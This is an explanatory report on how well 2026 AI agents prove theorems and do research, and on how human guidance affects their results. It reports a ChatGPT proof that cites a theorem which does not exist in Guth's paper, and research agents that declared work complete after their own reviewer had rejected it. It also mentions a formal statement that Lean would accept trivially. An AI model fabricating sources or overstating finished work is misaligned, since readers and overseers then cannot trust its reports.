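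ProofCouncil and the UCLA system are both scaffolds built mainly around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so the table also shows how much the scaffolds added. On the nine problems ProofCouncil submitted, it passed six and ChatGPT alone passed four. The UCLA system passed the same five problems as ChatGPT alone, at 41 times the cost.

The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Richard Schwartz had spent about four years, on and off, solving a problem about paper Möbius bands, and he contributed a variant of it. Three systems solved the variant by adapting his published proof. One solution reused his terminology and labels without citing him, and a journal would probably have rejected it for that.

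The only problem that all four systems passed came from Sucharit Sarkar, who wrote beforehand that its novelty was in the definition. He and his collaborators had devised a new kind of geometric complex and wanted to know whether it was always contractible, meaning it could shrink continuously to a point. They spent two or three hours trying to prove part of the claim that it was, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately, as did all four systems. A single problem can't establish much, but here people had done the difficult part, devising the definition, before the systems started.

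No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem from Larry Guth. ChatGPT's purported proof relied on a theorem that was essentially the result itself, which it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper contains no such theorem. Referees often complained that solutions covered routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, which makes natural-language proofs laborious to check. Each ChatGPT solution cost between $8 and $16 to produce, and two or three specialists then had to check it.

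### Famous open problems

Several announcements in 2026 concerned much harder questions. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a proposed upper limit on how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 1 August, OpenAI announced new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, several of them posed by Erdős.

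Bloom had criticised using Erdős problems to measure AI progress, because many of the ones AI had solved were forgotten problems that familiar techniques could solve. He makes an exception for the unit-distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183. All three were famous and the subject of numerous papers, and he considers their solution by AI a watershed. Other AI proofs have been checked less. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, notes that collections such as Bloom's contain dozens of them. Experts have not yet vouched for a substantial number of these, and some submitters admit they aren't qualified to do so.

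Announcements are also weak evidence of how often AI succeeds. As Tao points out, companies and researchers publicise successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of claims about AI and open problems, presents its findings as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a count of problems solved.

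Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set out to measure the success rate properly in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 65 open problems for their difficulty and interest, and these became 68 conjectures written in Lean. Each agent had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours, and could succeed by proving either the conjecture or its negation. It had no human guidance or internet access, but it could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

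A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. These results may understate the models' mathematical ability, because an agent could find a correct argument and then fail to translate it into Lean. Some proofs also rely on standard results missing from Lean's library, which the agent must then prove as well.

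Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it resolved five conjectures:

| Problem | What Astra showed | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Disproof: sets of whole numbers with distinct subset sums can be denser than Erdős conjectured | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Disproof: if a graph is close enough to two-colourable, three colours are enough | 6 of 6 | $47 |
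| 126 | Proof: the sums of pairs from a set of whole numbers must involve many different primes | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proof: a graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof: every fraction from 1 up to (but not including) 2 is the growth exponent for some forbidden graph | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture. Astra made two to five complete attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures and resolved none of them. The proof checker identified the few successes automatically, as a reliable score would.

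Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, which has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for suitable large *n*, the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

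### A short proof of an old conjecture

Astra's proof for problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, shows what an agent can contribute to a question it has been given. The conjecture is that every graph with *n* vertices and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges, where *n* is at least *k*, contains every tree on *k* vertices. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. For example, any graph with 10 vertices and 11 edges should contain every four-vertex tree.

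In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. Take every possible ordering of the graph's *n* vertices. In each ordering, count the edges that meet the first vertex, and add up the counts. Each vertex comes first in (*n* − 1)! orderings and each edge has two ends, so a graph with *m* edges gives a total of 2*m*(*n* − 1)!.
2. Choose a tree *T* with *k* vertices. An inductive argument shows that the total is at most *C(T)* + (*k* − 2)*n*!, where *C(T)* counts the cases in which a copy of *T* appears in a particular position near the start of the ordering.
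3. If the graph contains no copy of *T*, then *C(T)* is zero. This gives 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!, which simplifies to *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2.
4. A graph with more edges than this must therefore contain *T*.

The first and last steps are routine. The new idea is to count edges over all orderings, which makes the induction in step 2 possible. Chung's collection of Erdős problems on graphs called the conjecture one of the most tantalizing problems in its field, but Adamczewski and Bloom describe the proof as surprisingly short and elegant.

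### What a proof checker does not check

A proof assistant such as Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement correctly translates what the mathematician meant. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats checking the proof and reviewing the statement's meaning as separate tasks.

Consider problem 242, the Erdős–Straus conjecture. For every whole number *n* above 2, it claims that there are whole numbers *x* < *y* < *z*, all at least 1, such that

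*4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z*.

Lean rounds down by default when dividing whole numbers, so 4/5 becomes 0 and 4/3 becomes 1. Suppose someone forgot to specify fractions when translating the conjecture. For any *n* above 4, the left side would be 0, and setting *x*, *y* and *z* to 2, 3 and 4 would make the right side 0 too. For *n* = 3 or 4, the left side would be 1, and 1, 2 and 3 would work. Lean would accept this as a complete proof, but it would be irrelevant to the conjecture, which is still open.

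A careful reader would catch that mistake, but sometimes the original wording is ambiguous. Problem 741 refers to the "density" of a set of whole numbers, meaning roughly the proportion of all whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets, this proportion never settles on a single value. For example, the share of numbers from 1 to *N* that begin with the digit 1 keeps swinging between about 11% and 56% as *N* grows. Mathematicians can define density as the upper or lower limit of these swings, or consider only sets for which the proportion settles.

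The answer to the first part of problem 741 depends on which kind of density is meant. George Tsoukalas and colleagues' proof-search agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the version for lower density is still open. Bloom's website now marks the problem as solved, but that depends on a human judgement about what "density" means.

The same agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in an open library of formalised problems. It resolved nine statements from seven problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those problems as unambiguously resolved. For one of the other three, the agent had settled only a variant.

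In their own benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom use a checker that compares each submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture, so an agent can't succeed by proving a similar statement or changing a definition to make the conjecture trivial. The checker relies on the trusted copy being right, and ensuring that took human work. Bloom chose between competing formal versions of some problems and reviewed every statement that an automated pipeline had translated. When a problem was not well-posed and contained several possible questions, he picked the one that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest.

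Each task had to be something an agent could prove or disprove, so some questions had to be changed. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, for example, asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the question became three conjectures, one for each number.

### New ideas inside a given question

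An exact question doesn't contain the ideas needed to answer it, so an agent given only the question has to do more than carry out people's ideas. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. An agent that receives only a theorem has to find those lemmas itself, so it must pose some questions of its own.

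There is good evidence that agents can answer exactly stated mathematical questions. Problem 5 of the second First Proof batch was about the long-term behaviour of a randomly changing system, and its three human authors had spent four to five weeks on it. The agent ProofCouncil found a different argument with a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

For problem 126, Erdős wanted to improve on a proof that the number of different primes grows at least as fast as log *n*, where *n* is the size of the set. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √*n*. For a set of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, this raises the lower bound from about 14 to 1,000. Astra also gave two other proofs, apparently distinct, with smaller powers of *n*.

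People did not always correctly tell the agents whether to prove or disprove a statement, either. Erdős and his co-authors suspected that a graph of the kind described in problem 74 could have infinite chromatic number, however close it was to two-colourable, but Astra showed that this was false.

The originality of these proofs is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Bloom considers the proof for problem 571 the most difficult of the five, but it is not yet clear how it relates to the substantial earlier work on the problem.

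On one First Proof problem, an agent came close to a useful change of perspective but missed it. The problem was to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. The human authors' main insight was to connect the inequality to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, an almost 40-year-old problem about sums of numbers. They could then use an existing theorem to prove the inequality for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

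ProofCouncil arrived at a criterion that was an instance of the same conjecture, but it did not recognise the connection. It therefore missed the existing theorem and proved the inequality only for particular values of *p*, including a family that appeared to be new. The referees still passed the solution. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the human authors considered spotting this connection the most important part of their own proof.

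The evidence suggests that agents can find new lemmas and constructions when they have a theorem to aim for, because they can test each idea by whether it helps to complete the proof. This is also the appeal of formalising alignment problems so that theorem provers can work on them. A new definition has no comparable test when nobody has yet decided what it should help to prove.

### Proposing concepts and conjectures

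Computers have been proposing mathematical concepts for decades. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's program AM started with basic ideas about sets and modified their definitions, using rules of thumb Lenat had written to decide which results were interesting. It rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat and John Seely Brown later attributed much of this success to the programming language, in which small changes to a definition often produced another meaningful definition.

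In 2021, researchers at DeepMind and Oxford divided this work differently. They trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from a list of geometric properties, and then examined which of these the network relied on. The mathematicians among them used that information to define a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it related to the signature. Their first conjecture was false, but they proved a corrected version.

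AI's ability to prove theorems is much easier to measure than its ability to produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they had no concrete proposals for experiments to test the latter. Jiang and colleagues list generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities for future research.

One problem in the second First Proof batch asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain coefficients, meaning a family of objects whose number always equals the coefficient. Many families can satisfy that condition, and mathematicians prefer natural ones that help explain the result. ProofCouncil, the UCLA system and ChatGPT each found a different valid interpretation, and all three passed. The referees liked ProofCouncil's best and thought it simpler than the human authors' version, but also more contrived. They found the other two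 slightly unnatural. The referees had no step-by-step procedure for judging naturalness, as they did for checking correctness.

Tao considers theory building at least as significant as solving problems. He argues that solving a problem takes much more than a proof. Mathematicians also have to verify the proof, explain it clearly, absorb its ideas into their own work and eventually fit it into the standard theory of the subject. In that last stage, they restate the result in its natural generality and look for the right proof, which may not be the first one. Tao thinks this stage is the most valuable and the least suited to optimisation by AI. He also points out that AI systems learn from the theories that earlier mathematicians refined in this way.

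Bloom has begun this work on Astra's disproof of problem 1. Astra constructed a sequence of matrices and used them to build the required sets. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found this a more natural way to see why it works.

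## Experiments that vary how much guidance humans give

Researchers can better measure how much human guidance matters by giving one agent the same task several times and changing only what it receives from people. Scores and theorems show only what agents can do once people have supplied a question and a way to check the answer.

Several groups have run experiments that vary how much guidance humans give agents. Most varied the hints about method or the details missing from the instructions. None of the studies here compared a well-chosen question with a badly chosen one.

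### One task at three levels of guidance

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model, GPT-2, as quickly as possible. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned its successive records into tasks for agents. In the first task, the agent starts from a script that takes 45 minutes to train the model. Human competitors had cut that time to 31.4 minutes.

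Someone who wanted help with this kind of work could give an agent three different amounts of guidance:

1. A general aim, such as "make language models cheaper to train". The agent has to decide which models matter, whether to save time, electricity or data, and how good the trained model must be.
2. A question with a measure. The agent must change the script so that GPT-2 reaches a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight H100 graphics processors. (Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on.) The agent still has to find a method.
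3. A question with a measure and a method. The agent also receives an outline of the human solution. For the first record, this includes encoding each word's position by rotating its vectors, processing twice as much text per training step and lowering the learning rate to zero at the end.

Zhao and colleagues compared giving only the question with giving the question and a method. The competition's organisers had already done the problem framing, which means turning the general aim into the question.

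That earlier step affects what counts as progress. One record came from Muon, a new rule for updating the model's parameters, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes and later proved useful for much larger models. Another came from reducing the batch size, which saved about four seconds. Both are improvements under the speedrun's measure. Someone who cares about large models would need a different measure to tell which one matters, and hints about batch sizes would not provide that measure.

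### Hints about method

Zhao and colleagues scored agents by the fraction of the human speed-up they recovered:

*FSR = (t(old) − t(agent)) / (t(old) − t(human))*.

In the first task, an agent that cut the time to 40 minutes would recover 5 of the 13.6 minutes, for an FSR of 0.37.

The starting script, the target and the hardware stayed the same across conditions. The hints came as pseudocode (an informal outline of the program), a prose description, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination of these. The experiment covered 19 tasks, four models, five scaffolds and six hint conditions, with each combination repeated three times, for a total of 6,840 runs.

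Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the human speed-up on average. With hints, the results depended on the model and the form of the hint. These are the average FSRs in the scaffold that did best overall:

| Model | Pseudocode | Prose | Mini-paper | Pseudocode and prose | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
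| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The best agent recovered less than half of the speed-up even when given three descriptions of the human solution. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it tried to make the complicated changes and broke the script, whereas without a hint it often left the script almost unchanged. One record relied on a software module that may have been too new for the models to know. Adding the module's documentation lowered o3-mini's FSR on that task from 0.10 to 0.06.

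So a hint about method helps an agent only if the agent can carry it out. These were 2025 models, and better ones might use the hints more effectively or need them less. In Anthropic's August 2026 study of alignment failures, agents did about as well without a researcher's proposal as with one, which fits the second possibility, though the tasks were quite different.

Hints can have much larger effects when they supply the agent's plan. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's average score on hard workplace tasks, which are not research, rose from 0.24 to 0.83 as human-written hints became stronger. The score reflects less of the agent's own ability as the hints contain more of the plan.

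The quality of guidance can matter too. *From Tasks to Turns* (2026) compares synthetic guidance in the style of an expert with guidance in the style of an ordinary user. The expert style supplied new information about twice as often (15.7% versus 7.6%). On the Terminal task set, the expert style raised quality from 70.65% to 81.04%. On two other sets, agents scored between 98% and 100% with either style, which left almost no room for improvement.

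### Nudges to a stuck agent

Sometimes a person tells the agent to abandon its current approach without suggesting another. *Pando* (2026), a paper on interpretability, includes a log of the 22 inputs that people gave a research agent over 25.5 hours. After nearly four hours of small adjustments with little progress, they told it to "try radical approaches". The agent then came up with a new approach itself, and progress resumed. A more specific suggestion, to try a technique the agent had already considered and set aside, didn't help.

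*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports a similar intervention. When progress stalled, people revised the agent's instructions to favour structural changes over adjusting settings. The agents in *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study of search in telecom support tickets, also preferred local improvements to changes to the overall design.

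Each record covers a single project, and nobody ran the same agent without the nudge, so it might have recovered unaided. If the nudges did help, it was because a person noticed that the current line of work had stopped producing results and redirected the agent, without supplying an idea. In all three projects, people had set the question beforehand.

### Expert knowledge of the subject

An earlier experiment gave agents background knowledge instead of a solution. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) took 102 data-analysis tasks from 44 publications in fields such as bioinformatics and psychology. Agents had to write a program for each task. They were tested both without expert knowledge and with up to three pieces of it, which explained scientific terms, gave formulas or showed how to use a tool.

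One task was to train a model that predicts a drug's toxicity and approval status. To pass, the model had to score at least 0.77 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The expert knowledge consisted of a description of the dataset and a recommendation for how to encode molecules as numbers. The goal and the pass mark were the same in both conditions.

The knowledge made little difference. The best of the main agents, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 33 tasks without it and 35 with it. GPT-4o in one scaffold went from 20 to 28, while OpenAI's o1-preview went from 43 to 42. Of the 17 combinations of model and scaffold, ten improved and seven got worse.

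Part of the reason is that the experts recommended specialised tools that the agents did not know how to use. The share of Claude's programs that ran without errors fell from 92.2% to 86.3%. Letting Claude run and correct its programs helped far more. Even without expert knowledge, this roughly doubled the number of tasks it solved. These models are two years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They also measure only the effect of the experts' direction, since the experts did not change the question or the test of success.

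### Missing details and the chance to ask

Instructions can also be incomplete. A scientist may ask for a research proposal without mentioning the budget, or a customer may ask for a program and leave out a requirement. The agent can then guess the missing information or ask for it.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *HAS-Bench*, a set of tasks in which a simulated person holds information that the agent lacks. They ran GPT-4.1 on the same coding and research tasks in three conditions: alone, in a back-and-forth with the simulated person, and with the person volunteering relevant information at a fixed point.

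| Tasks | Agent alone | Back-and-forth | Information volunteered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research (30 tasks) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Coding (115 tasks) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |

The improvement on research tasks is the largest effect of human participation in the benchmark. On coding, the agent did better when the person volunteered information than when the agent could ask for it, so it probably didn't ask for everything it needed.

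Other models made much less use of the simulated person. Claude Sonnet 4 passed none of the research tasks, alone or with help, and usually submitted a finished proposal for them after very little interaction. On coding tasks, however, help doubled its pass rate from 26.1% to 52.2%. DeepSeek-V3 passed 20% of the research tasks both with and without help.

These numbers warrant caution because GPT-4.1 played the person and judged the results, and the only two models that gained on research tasks were GPT-4.1 and its smaller version. The benefit of asking also depends on how much information Wu and colleagues chose to hide. The experiment measures how well an agent obtains and uses missing information, but not how often real research questions have such gaps.

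The back-and-forth condition also mixes two kinds of human input, because the simulated person could supply details missing from the question by answering queries and could judge drafts by giving feedback. In both roles, the person already knew what a good result would look like. Someone with an ill-posed problem often doesn't know that, in which case the agent's questions may not have answers yet.

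### Problems distilled from published papers

Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *AInstein*, removed the method from published research and kept the problem. The material was 1,214 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The procedure had three steps:

1. A language model turned each paper's abstract into a short problem statement that omitted the solution.
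2. Another model proposed a solution without searching the literature, and revised it in response to criticism from itself and an outside model.
3. A judge model decided whether the proposal was a feasible and complete solution, and whether it also matched the published approach.

Depending on the set-up, the best solver, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 70–79% of the problems and reached the published approach on 14–19%. In most cases, then, the judge accepted a different approach.

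Calling the proposals successful is generous, because nobody implemented them. A second judge gave success rates of 82–88%, and one of the two judges was GPT-OSS-120B itself. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that AI-generated ideas often look weaker once someone implements them.

People also disagree about the proposals. Twenty AI researchers compared models' proposals with published solutions without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they thought the model's proposal solved the problem better 73.5% of the time. But their agreement on this question was only 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Mishra and colleagues held their own blind tournament, the human abstracts won 17 of 18 comparisons.

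### How much a problem statement already contains

Even if the success rate were reliable, it would apply only to problems that people had already framed. One problem in the set is how to design an associative memory (a network that retrieves stored patterns) for hierarchical data, given that Euclidean geometry distorts deep, tree-like structures. The published answer was to use hyperbolic geometry, and both models that Mishra and colleagues examined found that answer.

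The statement gives the solver a strong clue by identifying Euclidean geometry as the trouble. A tree in which every branch splits into three has 3 branches at the first level and 59,049 at the tenth. In the ordinary plane, a circle's circumference grows only tenfold when its radius grows from 1 to 10, so the branches soon run out of room. A solver who knows that circles in hyperbolic space grow exponentially, as trees do, is already most of the way to the solution.

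The researchers had to work out that geometry was the trouble. If they had started from "this memory makes too many mistakes on our data", they could have blamed the memory's size, the training procedure or the data. The problem statement rules out these explanations before the solver begins.

The goal in another problem statement is to improve how graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects, estimate their own uncertainty on devices with limited resources. The published solution used networks that imitate the brain's electrical spikes and suit low-power hardware. The restriction to such devices fits this solution particularly well, and researchers with a different method in mind might never have included it.

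Mishra and colleagues checked the statements for leaks. On ten-point scales, the statements scored about 2 for giving away the solution and between 8 and 9 for fidelity to the original research challenge. But a high fidelity score means the statements kept the original framing, and checking for leaked methods won't detect a leaked diagnosis of the problem.

But a good framing was not always enough. A third statement is about how to make AI agents faster without changing their behaviour, given that each action must wait for the one before. The published solution was to guess the next few actions, start them early, and discard any that turn out wrong, a technique borrowed from computer processors. Although the statement included both the bottleneck and the constraint, the models proposed only storing earlier results and compiling the agent's instructions to run locally, so the human contribution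 in this case included the solution as well as the framing.

The experiment also tests, on a small scale, how a question's wording affects the result. Three models each wrote problem statements from the same abstracts, so the underlying question stayed the same. Mistral-24B's versions were the most ambiguous, scoring about 5.4 out of 10 against about 3 for the others. GPT-OSS-120B still succeeded on 76–79% of Mistral's versions, compared with 70–74% of its own. Vague statements may be easier to satisfy because the judge compares the solution with the statement.

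### Showing agents the grading criteria

Mishra and colleagues also varied what the solver knew about how its work would be graded. They used a separate benchmark of 2,645 research-planning problems, each with ten grading criteria. In one condition, the solver and its critic wrote their own criteria, and in another they saw the benchmark's.

Seeing the real criteria improved scores by 24.3% on machine-learning problems, 26.1% on general scientific ones and 22.6% on biomedical ones. Methods that did not reveal the criteria improved scores by only about 2–4%. On the machine-learning problems, the self-written criteria covered roughly 70% of the real ones. Most of what they missed was specific to the problem, such as a named technique or a particular test.

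These gains come partly from seeing the grading criteria in advance, and some criteria also guide the method by naming techniques. The missing 30% is informative because those requirements could not be reliably inferred from the problem statement, so a person had to supply them. The experiment cannot show whether they were the right requirements, because the real criteria also determined the final score.

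### Narrowing the research direction

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to varying the question itself. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, received a research direction and summaries of the papers that a human-written paper had cited. It had to propose a problem, a gap in existing work, a motivation and a method. A judge model then scored the proposal's similarity to the human paper's idea from 0 to 1.

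Si and colleagues stated the research direction at four levels of detail, from a broad field to a narrow scope, while trying not to reveal the human paper's problem or method. For example, a direction might narrow from "agent safety" to attacks on agents, then to instructions hidden in web pages, and then to hidden instructions aimed at shopping agents. The AI's ideas resembled the human idea more closely with each added level of detail.

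This is evidence that people's choice of topic steers what agents propose, but not that the proposals got better. A narrower topic leaves fewer possible ideas, so some increase in resemblance to the human idea would be likely anyway. An agent could also get a low score for proposing a better idea than the human one.

The best proposal for each of the 152 papers scored 0.29 on average when the direction was stated broadly. These proposals fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the research problem, but only 12% of those about the method. The agents recovered the general problem more easily than the particular gap or approach, even though the list of cited papers was a clue to the human authors' question.

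Resemblance also varied with the type of paper, averaging 0.49 for empirical analyses, 0.32 for new methods and 0.18 for benchmarks and evaluations, with 20 papers in each group. The lowest average was for the work most like choosing a measure of success, since designing a benchmark means deciding what to measure. But a topic may have many reasonable benchmarks, and a different one is not necessarily worse.

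All the papers had earned oral presentations at ICLR 2026, which few submissions do. Every direction, broad or narrow, therefore led towards a question that reviewers already thought worth asking. Si and colleagues varied how much of that question the agent could infer, but they never gave it a direction that led towards a poor question.

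## Research questions given without a score

Most research questions come without a score. The researcher has to decide which experiments would answer the question, notice when an approach has failed, and judge when the answer is good enough. Three studies published between July and October 2026 tested whether agents can do this. In all three, people chose the question, but the studies differed in how much the agents were told about what would count as a good answer.

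### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the shadow evaluation, in which researchers with an unpublished paper grade an agent's attempt at the same question as they would a conference submission. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training. The researchers have worked on the question for months, so they can examine the agent's work much more closely than an ordinary conference reviewer, who may know little about the topic. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, suggested the idea, according to the team's essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

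The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. One, from the UK institute, was about the personalities of language models. Training a model on cheerful text changes its parameters, and subtracting the old parameters from the new ones gives a direction that should make the model more cheerful. The question was whether such directions form a structured space in which people can measure, combine and control a model's traits. The agent had to produce a method for shifting traits, evidence on whether the shifts were independent, and a test on a behaviour it had not trained the model for.

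The other paper, from a group at the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. These models read labelled examples and label new cases without further training. Their accuracy can fall unnoticed when the new cases differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but stays silent when the data change harmlessly, for instance if the patients are younger but just as easy to diagnose. Nobody has the correct labels for the new cases yet, so the alarm can't measure accuracy directly. The method also had to use some property specific to this kind of model.

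Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each project in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. The agent had $3,000 of credit for model use, separate credit for GPUs, a virtual computer, and full web access. It could delegate work to subagents, which were other instances of the model with their own instructions. One subagent saw only the finished paper and reviewed it on a NeurIPS form, and three outside AI tools also offered reviews. The agent could always check its remaining time and money.

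People intervened three times. They fixed a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline from five days to six because the agents rated their own drafts below the standard for acceptance, and asked for a rewrite because the papers were almost unreadable.

### What the original authors thought

Both papers were clear rejections. On the overall scale, 1 means "strong reject" and 6 means "strong accept".

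| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Before the runs, nine of the eleven study coauthors surveyed expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. Apart from the scaffold fault, this didn't happen. The original authors found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and close to the ideas they had first tried themselves.

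David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, thought one of its minor findings was significant. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. When the agent trained models only on the style of such answers, they did not show this wider misbehaviour.

Viet Nguyen reviewed the alarm paper. The paper's agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no signal from inside the model could. Nguyen called this "proof by example". In his experience the signals it tried don't work, so the agent probably observed correctly but inferred too much from those results.

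The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's outputs. Guessing would score 0.5, and the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial shifts in the data but only 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen thought the alarm was either an existing method or part of another one.

### Five ways the agents went wrong

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and identified five failure modes.

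The agents had poor judgement about the standard for publishable research. In the personality project, the agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), although psychology has established lists of traits. It measured each trait mainly by the share of words that came from its own list for that trait. Africa pointed out that this could be circular, since a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words even if nothing else about it has changed.

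The agents also responded uncreatively to weaknesses in their research design, narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The reviewing subagent never recommended accepting either paper, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. For example, it called the five traits "hand-picked" and warned that a null result from six statistics did not show that nothing else would work. Africa noticed that each time the agent gave up an idea, it moved on to a smaller and duller one. Nguyen praised the alarm paper for documenting its limitations thoroughly but gave it the lowest possible mark.

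Third, the agents failed to backtrack from dead ends. The agent on the alarm project considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it never went back to looking for a new approach. Instead, it changed its goal from building an alarm to arguing that no alarm could benefit from using the model's internals. The agents could have started subagents with no knowledge of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. The rules may have contributed, since Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and gave the agents no option to report failure.

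The agents also managed time and money poorly. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235 on model use. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have little sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learn from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

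Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. The agent on the personality project planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours of exploration, but it stopped after five hours, when the first method gave some positive results. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for exceeding its nine-page limit. Each agent had one paid credit for the best outside reviewing tool, but one agent never used it. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the drift to the scaffold repeatedly condensing the agent's history during long runs to fit the model's limited memory, which weakens the effect of the instructions.

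These categories overlap. Stopping exploration early, for example, breached instructions, but it was also poor judgement about the evidence and poor use of time. The study's coauthors disagree about the underlying cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see faulty reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", where the agent commits to an early conclusion.

### A second model

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems. Whenever the agent stopped early, the scaffold got a new AI review of the paper and restarted the agent.

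The result was similar, with experiments too small to support firm conclusions, no new contribution, and badly formatted figures. Unlike the other agents, which spent too little, this one spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. Its one improvement on the earlier run was to find and use data with a real shift instead of relying almost entirely on artificial shifts. Kirgis and colleagues give no marks from the original authors for this run, so the comparison depends on their own reading of it.

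The amount of reasoning mattered more. In pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked on both questions without extended reasoning, and its papers were so poor that the team didn't send them to the original authors. The team then asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold based on these failures. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, which was one of the faults it was supposed to correct.

### How far two papers can take us

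The sample is only two questions and five runs, including the pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa added that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, though he would not put this in a formal review. His team wanted a space that people could search when designing future personalities, but the question given to the agent did not mention searching.

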